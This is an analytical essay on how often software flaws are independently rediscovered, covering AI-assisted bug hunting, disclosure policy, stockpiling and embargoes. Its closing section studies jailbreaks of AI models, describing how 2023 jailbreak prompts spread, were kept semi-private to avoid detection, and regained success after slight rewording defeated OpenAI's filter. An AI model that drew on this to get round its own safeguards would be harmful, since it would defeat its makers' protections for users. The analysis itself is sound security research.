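The collision that spring with the most precisely recorded dates involved a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, which let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. It combined two errors in the kernel's networking code. Hyunwoo Kim reported one of them to the kernel's security team on 30 April 2026. Nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen reported the same error, with code to reproduce it.

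This apparent rediscovery may not have been independent. Kim sent a proposed patch to a public mailing list on the same day as his report, and the published timeline doesn't show whether Chen saw it. Both may also have been following Copy Fail, a closely related kernel flaw that other researchers had found earlier. That would explain the timing at least as well as a shared tool would.

A week later, on 7 May, Linux distributors agreed to keep the details secret for five days. The same day, an outsider who didn't know about the agreement published a working exploit. The fix was already visible in the kernel's public code, and the security researcher Brad Spengler had said publicly that it resembled the fix for Copy Fail. The outsider worked out the flaw from the fix and wrote the exploit from that, so this was not a rediscovery. Kim then released everything.

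The same problem may affect some of the duplicates that Kroah-Hartman described. Kernel developers often discuss patches publicly, so a second group may learn of a flaw from a proposed patch in the few days before maintainers merge it. Maintainers can see that two reports came from different people, but they can't always tell whether the second person found the flaw independently.

### The same model run twice

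If a model gave everyone the same answer, as Bachmeyer assumed, two runs on the same code would find the same flaws. Researchers have tested this several times, and whether two runs find the same flaw depends heavily on the flaw.

One small test used phpIPAM, a web program for managing network addresses. Eddie Zhang knew of an unpublished flaw in it, which AI models could not have learned about in training. PentesterLab reports that Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, missed the flaw. Strix, an autonomous AI tool, also missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The most capable models available found it inconsistently, but a local model that went through the program file by file found it every time.

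Almost every model recognised the flaw once its review reached the right file, so the searches differed mainly in which files the models read. PentesterLab doesn't report how many runs it did, and we can't estimate a rate from a single flaw. But its results show that the harness (the software that gives a model its files, tools and instructions) can matter more than the model.

Larger experiments repeated identical searches and counted how many findings recurred. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, scanned ten small JavaScript programs five times with each of five Claude set-ups. Their employer, Snyk, sells a conventional scanner, and they sorted the findings by whether that scanner also reported them. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs, using a small OpenAI model, of a system that searches for repeats of already patched flaws. Simecek,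 Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, ran ten cheap models four times each on flaws that another AI system had already found. In the table's figures for Tal and Simecek, a flaw found by two models, or by one model in two set-ups, counts twice.

| Study | Findings | Identical runs | Distinct findings | Found in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues | Also reported by Snyk's scanner | 5 | 158 | 85% |
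| Tal and colleagues | All others | 5 | 161 | 14% |
| *The History Is the Detector* | All | 10 | 243 | 23% |
| Simecek and colleagues | Correct rediscoveries | 4 | 1,007 | 38% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a finding is less likely to appear in all of ten runs than in all of four. But in every study, some findings recur in every run and many appear in only one or a few. In *The History Is the Detector*, 56 findings appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. Based on the published averages, a second run repeated about three quarters of the first run's findings.

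Tal and colleagues found that the models were most reliable on familiar mistakes, such as passing a visitor's text straight into a database command. Half of the findings that Snyk's scanner did not report appeared in only one of the five runs. Some of these were probably false alarms, which fits Bagnall's remark that Samba's invalid reports are each invalid in their own way. But all 25 model runs on one program reported a database attack in a function that only prints its input, so two people can independently report the same nonexistent flaw.

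Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, reviewed findings more strictly, counting only flaws that survived a further review. They ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice each on a real program whose flaws nobody had yet published. They measured the agreement between a model's two runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in either. The index ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. If the two runs found similar numbers of flaws, the second repeated between about half and nine tenths of the first's finds.

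### Different models on the same code

Searchers who use different models also find many of the same flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct security flaws across all 48 runs. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs. Two or more models found 227 of the flaws, and the other 38 (14.3%) were each found by a single model.

Those 38 are still far more than we would expect if all 265 flaws were equally easy to find. An average run found about 70 flaws, or 26% of the total, and at that rate fewer than 1% would have been found by only one model. So the models seem to find many of the same easy flaws, and each finds a few that the others miss. They also all worked from the same set of about 150 files, which makes agreement more likely than among people who choose for themselves where to look.

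Simecek and colleagues tested more directly whether a second AI can find what a first one found. They work for AISLE, whose AI system had found the 95 published flaws in their test. The best of their ten models correctly identified 65 of the 95 in four passes, and together the ten found 85. When the models also got a generated briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws, and 11 others went unfound by any model. Eighteen of the 21 were in web software written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 were in programs written in C, the language of the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Samba. The typical model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws, 63% of the PHP flaws and 31% of the C flaws.

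These figures overstate how often independent searchers would find the same flaw, because the researchers told each model which files to examine. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes this objection to such tests in general. A model may recognise a flaw when given the right files, but need many failed runs to find it unaided.

Searchers can miss a flaw even when they have a narrow target. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Each model had three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target in five of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none.

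Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven models search 12 parts of the Windows kernel without hints or access to the source code. The experiments found 146 previously unknown flaws in total. To compare the models, the researchers examined 110 cases in which a model found such a flaw. In 77 of them, another model had already inspected the same function at a comparable point in its search and never reported a distinct flaw there. Reading the right file was nearly enough to find the flaw in phpIPAM, but in the Windows kernel a model could read the faulty function and still miss the flaw.

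At first sight this is hard to square with the maintainers' duplicates, since the kernel and Samba are also written in C. The number of searchers probably explains much of the difference. If a single run has a chance $p$ of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of $n$ other runs finds it is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A flaw that one run in 20 finds has a 92% chance of turning up at least once in 50 further runs, compared with 5% for a flaw that one run in 1,000 finds. Models' findings can therefore vary a good deal from run to run and still include many duplicates once enough people use the models. Someone who finds a flaw in a single run can't tell which kind it is. These figures also assume that the other searchers look at the same code.

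The experiments measure the overlap between runs that researchers set up, not between strangers. Some researchers also meet real collisions when they report what their models find, but they seldom count them. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of models on mobile apps, lists 12 new findings that the apps' maintainers confirmed. The paper doesn't claim that its team found any of them first. It includes findings even if a maintainer said someone else had already reported them, but doesn't give the number of such cases.

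### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Bachmeyer mainly worried that the next person to run the tool might use the flaw in an attack instead of sending the maintainers a duplicate report. The closest thing to a test of this comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which published flaws attackers use. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combines two lists of flaws that people found with AI help, one from Garrity and one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Of the 1,061 flaws, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks, compared with a rate of 1.4% for all flaws in the first half of 2026. Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws don't seem more likely to attract attacks.

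That conclusion is reasonable, but the two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed list that attackers have used so far. The 1.4% is the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in those six months, divided by all the flaws published in the same period. The PDF edition of VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Without those, the 1.4% would fall to about 1.0%. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could be between about 0.8% and 2.2%, so nobody can yet say whether it is higher or lower than for other flaws.

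The figure is also weak evidence about rediscovery. All 1,061 flaws have public CVE entries, and an attacker can read about a published flaw and exploit it on computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. An attack is a sign of independent discovery only if it came before publication, and Garrity doesn't say how many of the 14 did. Of all 495 exploited flaws, 23% had evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication. If the same share held for the 14, about three would qualify, or 0.3% of the 1,061. Even those might not be rediscoveries, because attackers can learn of a flaw from a patch or a leak that comes before the CVE entry.

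The 0.3% would still be a poor estimate of the chance that an attacker knows about a given secret flaw. VulnCheck's count, like Google's yearly one, misses quiet attacks, so conspicuous ones are overrepresented. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, where attackers often try the same exploit on thousands of sites and security firms soon catch them. Attackers may also have found some of the 1,061 flaws but not used them before the patch arrived.

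Most AI-found flaws may not be on any such list yet. Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries. Attackers had used one of those 126. If a flaw is still private, an attack that uses it could go unnoticed or not be traced to that flaw. We would therefore expect few known attacks whether or not attackers have found many of the same flaws.

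## What the rates imply for reporting or keeping a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whether to report it or keep it secret without knowing whether an attacker has it too. Reporting gets the flaw fixed, but attackers can learn about it from the patch and exploit it against the many users who install patches late. Rescorla argued in 2004 that this harm may well outweigh the benefit, and that the evidence did not justify the effort people put into finding and publishing flaws.

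### Rescorla's inequality

Rescorla compares two ways a flaw can come to light. In one, a researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, and attackers target those who haven't installed it. These public attacks do damage $C_{pub}$. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it quietly, doing damage $C_{priv}$. Eventually someone notices, the vendor publishes a patch, and the same public attacks follow.

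If a researcher keeps quiet and nobody finds the flaw again, there is no damage. If an attacker does find it, which happens with probability $p$, users suffer both kinds. Reporting therefore lowers the expected damage only if

$$p\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub}) > C_{pub}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{C_{priv}}{C_{pub}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The less likely rediscovery is, the worse the private attacks must be for reporting to pay. The published rates give very different thresholds:

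| Chance of rediscovery | Source of the figure | Private attacks must do more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | RAND's yearly collision rate | 16 times the damage of public ones |
| 7.69% | Ozment's Microsoft bulletins | 12 times |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, four projects | 7 times |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 3.6 times |
| 50% | BUSBY's flaws within 5.07 years | the same damage |
| 75% | BUSBY's flaws within 9.53 years | a third of the damage |

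The formula uses the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, which nobody has measured. These rates count people who made flaws public, so they are a proxy for that chance.

Ozment counted Microsoft's duplicate credits to refute Rescorla's claim that $p$ is close to zero. The resulting rate of 7.69% does refute it, but is much too low to justify reporting under Rescorla's formula. Ozment's better argument is that the count covers only the months in which Microsoft was working on a patch. A flaw that nobody reports stays open for years, and the last two rows of the table show how much difference that makes.

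Rescorla argued that even if attackers eventually find every flaw, so that $p$ is one, reporting brings the damage forward, and most people would rather suffer it later. He discounted future damage by 3% to 12% a year and used a mean time to discovery of about four years. On those assumptions, reporting is worthwhile only if private attacks add at least 12% to the total damage at the low discount rate, or 52% at the high one. RAND's average of 6.9 years would raise the thresholds to about 21% and 88%.

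He doubted that private attacks add even 10%, partly because heavy use of a flaw alerts system administrators and partly because attackers' secrets were said to leak after about a month. Later evidence is mixed. The attacks that Bilge and Dumitras traced stayed private for most of a year on average, much longer than he supposed, but most were small, and attacks on the same flaws multiplied after disclosure. Whether the harm to a few hundred chosen victims outweighs the later harm to many more ordinary ones depends on who the victims are.

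The other side of the inequality has probably changed more. Rescorla noted that automatic patching would shrink $C_{pub}$ and strengthen the case for reporting. Browsers and phones now update themselves, so that case is stronger for them than it was in 2004. It has changed less for routers and industrial equipment.

He also argued that, since rediscovery is rare, the chance that somebody else has already found a given flaw is low, so a finder should act as the first discoverer unless there is evidence to the contrary. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that hadn't received enough study.

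### Sparse or dense

Rescorla's low $p$ depends on flaws being very numerous and found in more or less random order. Schneier, in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), asked whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably improves security. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different flaws, and fixing one leaves an attacker with thousands more. Geer (2015) argues in *The Undiscovered* that removing one flaw matters when there are six but not when there are 6,000.

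Dan Geer, who was chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, the American intelligence agencies' investment firm, thought flaws were scarce enough for the United States to buy up. Threatpost reported his proposal that the government pay ten times any competing bid and then publish everything it bought. He was partly worried about secrecy, and argued in a passage carried by Dailydave, a security mailing list, that people who find flaws for profit don't share them, so the share of attacks that use zero-days must rise. In the list's *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, a sceptic asked how anyone had measured that rise, and estimated that the industry caught about 30 zero-day exploits a year. Google's recent yearly counts are about three times as high, but better detection may explain some of the increase.

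Geer's plan for the government to buy vulnerabilities is hard to reconcile with his later arithmetic. In *Curves of Error*, Geer (2019) multiplies 40 flaws per thousand lines by 100 billion lines of code and gets four billion new flaws a year. Most of those are ordinary bugs, but if only one in 10,000 were a usable vulnerability, the government would still have 400,000 a year to buy.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from computing theory that the supply of vulnerabilities is in effect unlimited. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether they are free of vulnerabilities. Spring therefore favours fast patching and systems that survive break-ins over trying to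 remove every flaw. He adds that the number of vulnerabilities isn't fixed, because it depends on what the owner wants to allow. A server that answers internet address queries from anyone may work as intended in one organisation and be a vulnerability in another.

The theorems rule out a general method that works on all programs, but a particular program can still have few flaws, or none of a given kind, and people have proved this for small programs. So Spring's theory doesn't overturn the evidence from OpenBSD, where reports of the original flaws fell by half, though it suggests that nobody will ever be able to confirm that the last flaw is gone.

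For someone deciding whether to keep a flaw, the overlap between what searchers find matters more than the total number of flaws. Suppose an adversary holds 5% of the flaws that an agency finds. If the agency reports one, it certainly loses its own use of the flaw but has only a 5% chance of closing one the adversary holds, whether the software contains 60 flaws or 60,000. The total affects only how easily the adversary can replace a lost flaw. Low overlap therefore supports keeping the flaw whether flaws are sparse or dense. A reader named paul made the same argument in a comment on *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015). He wrote that patching helps when attackers and defenders search in the same places, even if flaws are dense, but not when they search in different places, even if flaws are sparse.

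Schneier believes that flaws are plentiful but still wants the government to err on the side of reporting them. He argues that some flaws are easier to find than others, so when one person finds a flaw, another probably soon will or recently has. He cites Heartbleed as evidence. The measured rediscovery rates, about 6% to 22%, are too low to support "probably" in general, though it may be right for the easiest flaws.

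A low rediscovery rate can also lead to a lot of harm when many people use the software. Suppose a flaw has a 5.76% yearly chance of rediscovery, and one finder in ten is an attacker who breaks into one device in a thousand. The last two rates are invented for illustration. If a billion devices run the software, the expected loss is 5,760 devices a year. If 10,000 run it, the expected loss is about one device every 17 years. The loss grows in proportion to the number of users, while the flaw's value to a spy depends on a few targets.

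The number of flaws a country loses to publication each year also depends on how many it holds. Schneier guessed that the United States had 100 or more, since it was willing to use four in Stuxnet. If 5.76% are published each year, a stockpile of 100 would lose about six in a typical year.

### Estimating how many flaws exist

Overlap can also be used to estimate the total, with a method called capture–recapture that biologists use for animals. Geer explains it with frogs. Catch some, mark them, let them go, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. With software, two people search the same program and compare lists. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

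$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one finder has 100 flaws, another has 80, and eight are on both lists. The second finder has found 8% of the first finder's flaws. If those 80 are also 8% of all the flaws in the program, it has 1,000. Together the two finders know of 172, which leaves about 828 that neither has found.

This estimate tends to be slightly too high when the numbers are small, and Geer recommends a corrected formula, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$, which gives 908. Chance can change the estimate more than this correction does. The same two people could easily have had four flaws in common, or 15, and the simple formula would then give 2,000 or 533.

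The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is false for software, and shared methods make it worse. Suppose the program really has 1,000 flaws, but both finders use a tool that can detect only 250 of them. They will have about 32 flaws in common, and the formula will give 250. It has then measured the reach of the tool. More generally, if flaws differ in how easy they are for both finders, the estimate comes out at about

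$$\frac{N}{1+\mathrm{Var}(p)/\bar p^{\,2}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average chance that one searcher finds a flaw and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much that chance varies. With ten easy flaws and 90 hard ones, as in the earlier example, the method would put the total at about 31 instead of 100. If everyone searched with the same few language models, a program could look nearly clean while the flaws those models miss stayed where they were.

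Finders who divide the work cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the number of flaws. Two people who search different files will find no flaws in common, which makes the estimate infinite. BUSBY's small overlap with public finders therefore can't settle whether flaws are sparse or dense, since a large pool of flaws and different search habits would both produce it.

Geer also points out that the population of flaws should stay the same between catches, but vendors patch flaws as people report them. He adds that the most skilled finders don't disclose what they find. He suggests having three or more firms test the same program independently, and he passes on advice from a 1993 study of design reviews at Bell Labs to group flaws of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately.

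He also describes a method that needs no second list. If searchers remove the same fraction of the remaining flaws in each period, a falling catch reveals the total:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1^2}{n_1-n_2}$$

In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, people reported 58 original flaws in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second. Extrapolating from that decline with the formula gives a total of about 112, and their fitted model implies about 129. The similar results are reassuring, but the estimates aren't independent, because both use the same reports and both would be wrong if people searched less in the later years. If the number of reported flaws doesn't fall at all, the formula gives no estimate, and Geer would take that as a sign that flaws are dense.

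### The Equities Process and "nobody but us"

In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several American agencies weigh the benefits of patching a flaw against those of using it, and they are meant to tell the vendor when patching matters more. Clary notes that officials first acknowledged the process after allegations that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about Heartbleed.

Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, used the term "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for flaws that only the United States could find or use. According to Schneier, the agency reports most of the flaws it finds and holds back some that it considers NOBUS. In Rescorla's terms, calling a flaw NOBUS means judging that $p$ is close to zero for that flaw. Schneier considers this approach sensible in general, but writes that many security specialists don't know how to make the judgement. In the RAND study, Ablon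 and Bogart found no trait that predicted which flaws would last, so an agency would need some other basis, such as who uses the software. A commenter on Schneier's essay gave the example that if China ran its government on its own operating system, a flaw in that system would endanger few other people. It is hard to see how anyone could judge a flaw to be NOBUS if a widely available language model can find it.

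Clary argues for keeping flaws secret. Each patch closes off a legitimate target, and if flaws stay secret for a long time and others rarely find them, reviewers acting in good faith would seldom vote to report one. Publishing a flaw also may not hold back an opponent for long. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes RAND's view that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. The FBI and the intelligence agencies have described reporting every flaw as unilateral disarmament.

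Schneier replies that a flaw left open everywhere harms the West more, because Western countries depend more on networked infrastructure than China or Russia does, and far more than North Korea does. The Review Group that President Obama set up after Edward Snowden's leaks concluded that the government should hold flaws only in rare cases and for short periods. In *Study*, a July 2017 CyberScoop report, Trey Herr said that if rediscovery was as common as his paper then found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. Dave Aitel, who ran the security firm Immunity, objected that Herr had confused the bugs bounty hunters find with those an adversary can find. Aitel said that measuring the real overlap "would require a clearance from all three countries", meaning the United States, China and Russia.

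Aitel's objection is sound, and it weakens Clary's reading of the RAND figures just as much, because Ablon and Bogart also measured overlap with public discoveries. An agency can't tell from either set of rates whether it is keeping the right number of flaws. The choice then depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which favours reporting flaws in software that hundreds of millions of people use.

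Critics also wanted to know how the agencies decide. In 2016, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, former officials at the National Security Council, proposed that the president put the process into an executive order, with more oversight by Congress and more published information. Clary thought greater openness might only increase the frustration unless the agencies also reported more flaws. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017.

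The Review Group's call to keep flaws only for short periods fits the rediscovery data poorly, though time limits make more sense as protection against theft. BUSBY's flaws had a rediscovery risk of roughly 14% to 21% in their first year and about 11% in each of the next two, so a flaw that has lasted a year is safer to keep than a new one.

### Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

In 2016 and 2017 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, and the group published the tool on 14 April. The WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers on 12 May, and NotPetya, a more destructive attack, used it in June. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, wrote that both attacks had drawn attention to the risk that criminals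 will use flaws a government keeps secret.

A rediscovery rate of zero would not have prevented either attack, because the attackers didn't have to rediscover anything. Independent finders rediscover the flaws in a stockpile one at a time, and mostly the easy ones, while a thief can take all of them at once, including those that nobody else would have found in 20 years. The chance of theft depends on how many people have access and how long the stockpile exists, and hardly at all on the flaws. If a stockpile of 100 flaws had a 2% yearly chance of theft (an invented figure), it would lose an average of two flaws a year to thieves, fewer than the six it would lose to publication, but a theft would take all 100 on one day.

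Stolen tools are also more dangerous than published flaws. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues, which found that attacks are fairly rare while only a description of a flaw is public but increase dramatically once a tool for exploiting it is available. Attackers can get a hint from a patch, but the Shadow Brokers gave them working code. Both outbreaks came after the patch, so Rescorla would class the damage as public exploitation, and installing the patch sooner would have prevented much of it.

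The leak also gave outsiders a small, direct sample of an agency's flaws. Others had already discovered one of the five serious flaws that Herr and colleagues counted. With only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, so the count is compatible with RAND's rate, Android's rate and much higher rates.

Schneier points out that every attack also risks revealing the flaw to the target government. He describes the reverse case too, in which the NSA learns through espionage that China has a particular zero-day. Both countries then certainly know of the flaw, and Rescorla's formula would favour reporting it if China is likely to use it. But China could then switch to a flaw that the NSA doesn't know about, and one of Schneier's readers added that China would learn from the patch that someone had been spying on it.

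### What a 90-day deadline risks

A finder who reports a flaw faces a smaller version of the same problem, because somebody else may find it while the vendor prepares the patch. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days. The chance of a second find in that time depends heavily on which data one uses:

| Evidence | Second find within 90 days | Out of 200 reported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, median 90-day interval | 0.87% | 2 |
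| RAND, average lifetime of 6.9 years | 3.5% | 7 |
| Atefi and colleagues' Chromium curve | about 10% | 20 |
| Herr and Schneier, Android | 19% | 38 |

The 3.5% figure assumes a constant risk, and using BUSBY's higher first-year risk would raise it to between 4% and 6%. For a vendor, the browser and Android figures are a better guide because they cover flaws that someone has already reported, while BUSBY's were flaws that a skilled group had chosen to keep. Stagefright probably inflated the Android figure, so a rate near 10% seems a fair guess for popular software before language models. Most of those second finders would be researchers, and it is unknown how many would be attackers.

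Shortening the deadline lowers the risk of a second report only a little. On the Chromium curve, the chance of one is about 3% in the first week, 5% in two weeks, 8% in 45 days and 10% in 90. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 45 therefore lowers the risk by only about two percentage points, because many duplicates arrive in the first days. Herr and Schneier's Android figures also level off, rising only from 19% at 90 days to just over 21% at 120.

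The main purpose of a disclosure deadline is to make vendors patch faster. A vendor bears only part of the harm a flaw does to its customers, so it has too little reason to hurry. Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this and concluded, in a passage reproduced in Householder's *Vulnerability Coordination and Concurrency* (2015), that vendors will patch too late unless someone threatens to publish, and that neither instant publication nor secrecy is generally best. Their argument depends on attackers rediscovering flaws, which is why Ozment thought measured rediscovery rates should help set the deadline. He also cites a model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan in which the best deadline depends on how hard the flaw is to patch, how dangerous it is and who uses the software.

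In practice, organisations chose round numbers for their deadlines. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, allows 45 days. An industry group's 2004 guidelines suggested starting from 30. Google added a 14-day grace period after it was criticised for publishing a flaw two days before the vendor's planned fix. The Chromium curve supports that change, because the chance of a second report rises by about half a percentage point between day 90 and day 104, whereas publishing without a patch is certain to expose every user. The grace period has to be short, though, because a vendor that could count on endless extensions would stop taking the deadline seriously.

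A CERT/CC case also shows when a long wait before disclosure makes little sense. CERT/CC found about 23,000 Android apps that failed to check whether they had a secure connection to the right server. Attackers were already intercepting such connections, and users could protect themselves by avoiding the apps, so CERT/CC at first gave vendors no warning. After vendors complained, it gave them seven days' notice.

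### Embargoes and simultaneous fixes in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline but began a trial of announcing some information early. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the affected vendor and product and gives the date the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. This is meant to help companies that build the affected software into their own products prepare to pass the patch on. Other searchers also learn where to look, which is a small risk for a product as large as Windows and a greater one for a small library.

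Linux developers already used much shorter periods. The kernel's security team would hold back a finished fix for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and the private mailing list on which Linux distributors share unpublished flaws limited embargoes to 14 days. In spring 2026, maintainers who were receiving duplicate reports within days asked whether even these periods were too long. Clemens Lang of Red Hat supported treating any flaw found with a language model as already public, which would leave little reason for an embargo.

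Bagnall, the Samba developer, answered that language models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, which makes it more important for everyone to release the fix at the same time. Rescorla had already mentioned persistent rumours in 2004 that attackers took patches apart to find the flaws they fixed. Exploits can appear quickly, as with Dirty Frag, where the exploit came out on the day the distributors' embargo began.

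Lang and Bagnall worry about different attackers. An embargo doesn't stop an attacker who has found the flaw independently, and each extra day helps that attacker. It does stop the larger number who would only learn of the flaw from a patch. If one distributor releases a fix on Monday and another on Friday, the second distributor's users are exposed for four days to anyone who can read the first one's code. An embargo of a few days, with a single release date for everyone, would largely solve both problems. The shape of the Chromium curve suggests that only a very short embargo would avoid many of the second finds.

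Telling more distributors about a flaw in advance lets more of them release the fix together, but it also makes a leak more likely. OpenSSL cited the risk of leaks as a reason for limiting advance notice after Heartbleed, and said its embargoes should last "days and weeks, not months or years". Users also differ in how soon they can act on a fix. Bagnall works alongside engineers whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, software for running data centres, yet their own workstations update small programs such as curl automatically. Publishing a curl fix as soon as it is ready therefore protects most users almost at once, while attackers may have weeks to study an OpenStack fix before the upgrade happens. Bagnall doubts that both projects should follow the same process.

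## Whether a privately found jailbreak is already known to attackers

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its maker trained it to refuse or set up filters to block. A tester who finds one has to make the same choice as someone who finds a software flaw. Attackers may already be using the jailbreak, or the tester may be the only person who has it. There seems to be no published rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, so a tester might be tempted to use a rate measured for software flaws.

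The software rates apply to jailbreaks only if researchers can tell whether two people found the same thing, and if that thing stays the same until somebody fixes it. Attackers must also search with roughly the same skill, effort and methods as the people whose finds were used to calculate the rates. Jailbreaks meet none of these conditions well, and some of the differences would raise the rates while others would lower them.

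### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Two reports usually count as the same software flaw if one patch fixes both. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, and two people can write quite different texts that work for the same reason. The rediscovery rate will be close to zero if only identical wording counts as a match, but it could be very high if every text that exploits the same weakness counts. The most useful rule is probably to treat two jailbreaks as the same if one fix stops both, as with software. The rate then depends on the fix, because a filter that recognises one wording may miss close variants, while a filter trained on many examples may stop all of them.

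Models and filters also change often. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace a filter for every user at once. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a company can retrain a separate filter far more often than the model itself, whose safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. Frequent changes leave less time for a second person to find a jailbreak while it still works, which lowers the rediscovery rate, as quick patching did for Chromium's development releases.

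Open-weight models are the opposite case, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model on their own computer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the makers can't patch a jailbreak afterwards. Others therefore have unlimited time to find the same jailbreak, and the chance that someone does can only rise.

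Three other differences raise the chance that attackers have a given jailbreak. Finding a kernel flaw takes training, but anyone with a chatbot account can try to jailbreak the model, so many more people are searching. People also post jailbreaks online, where attackers can copy them instead of having to rediscover them, though the model's maker can see them too. And one prompt may work on several companies' models, so attackers could find it while testing any of them.

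An attacker can test a software exploit in private, but a jailbreak of a hosted model has to pass through the company's servers, so a company that learns of a jailbreak can search its stored conversations for earlier uses. Bilge and Dumitras did a similar search of Symantec's download log for files they later knew to be malicious. Piet and colleagues built a tool that could help. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the question that came with it, then tries the jailbreak on other forbidden questions to see whether it still works. When they set the tool to flag 1% of harmless inputs by mistake, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks.

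If the search finds an earlier use, the company knows that somebody else had the jailbreak. If it finds none, attackers may still have it, because the logs may not go back far enough or the attackers may have developed it on another company's model. Outsiders can't run this check. Piet and colleagues say that testing on the companies' real traffic would be the most accurate method, but privacy restrictions rule it out.

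### Prompts that circulated in 2023

Attackers shared jailbreaks publicly during ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord (a chat service) and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared these jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, which suggests that most were amateurs. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

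The researchers linked prompts with similar text and found 131 groups. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and people posted versions of these for 42 days on average. The larger groups lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. These figures measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, not how long it stayed secret or kept working. Some groups may also have lasted longer than the data shows, because three of the 11 largest still had new posts in December 2023, when the collection ended.

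One group's prompts give a closer measure of how long jailbreaks stay secret. They began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay was apparently deliberate, since users had asked one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. We can't estimate an average from one group, but it shows that some attackers kept working jailbreaks semi-private for months. We don't see the groups whose members never leaked anything.

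Jailbreaks often kept working for months after they became public. Shen and colleagues took 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups and tried them with 390 forbidden questions on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The model answered about 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, because many concerned milder matters such as legal advice. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. An attacker in mid-2023 could copy a public prompt and so had little need to rediscover a tester's private one.

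After the November update, GPT-3.5 refused even simple arithmetic when the question came with one of the old prompts, presumably because OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Slightly altering the prompts raised the best success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. OpenAI had therefore fixed most of the jailbreaks if each wording counts separately, but far fewer if prompts that exploit the same weakness count as one.

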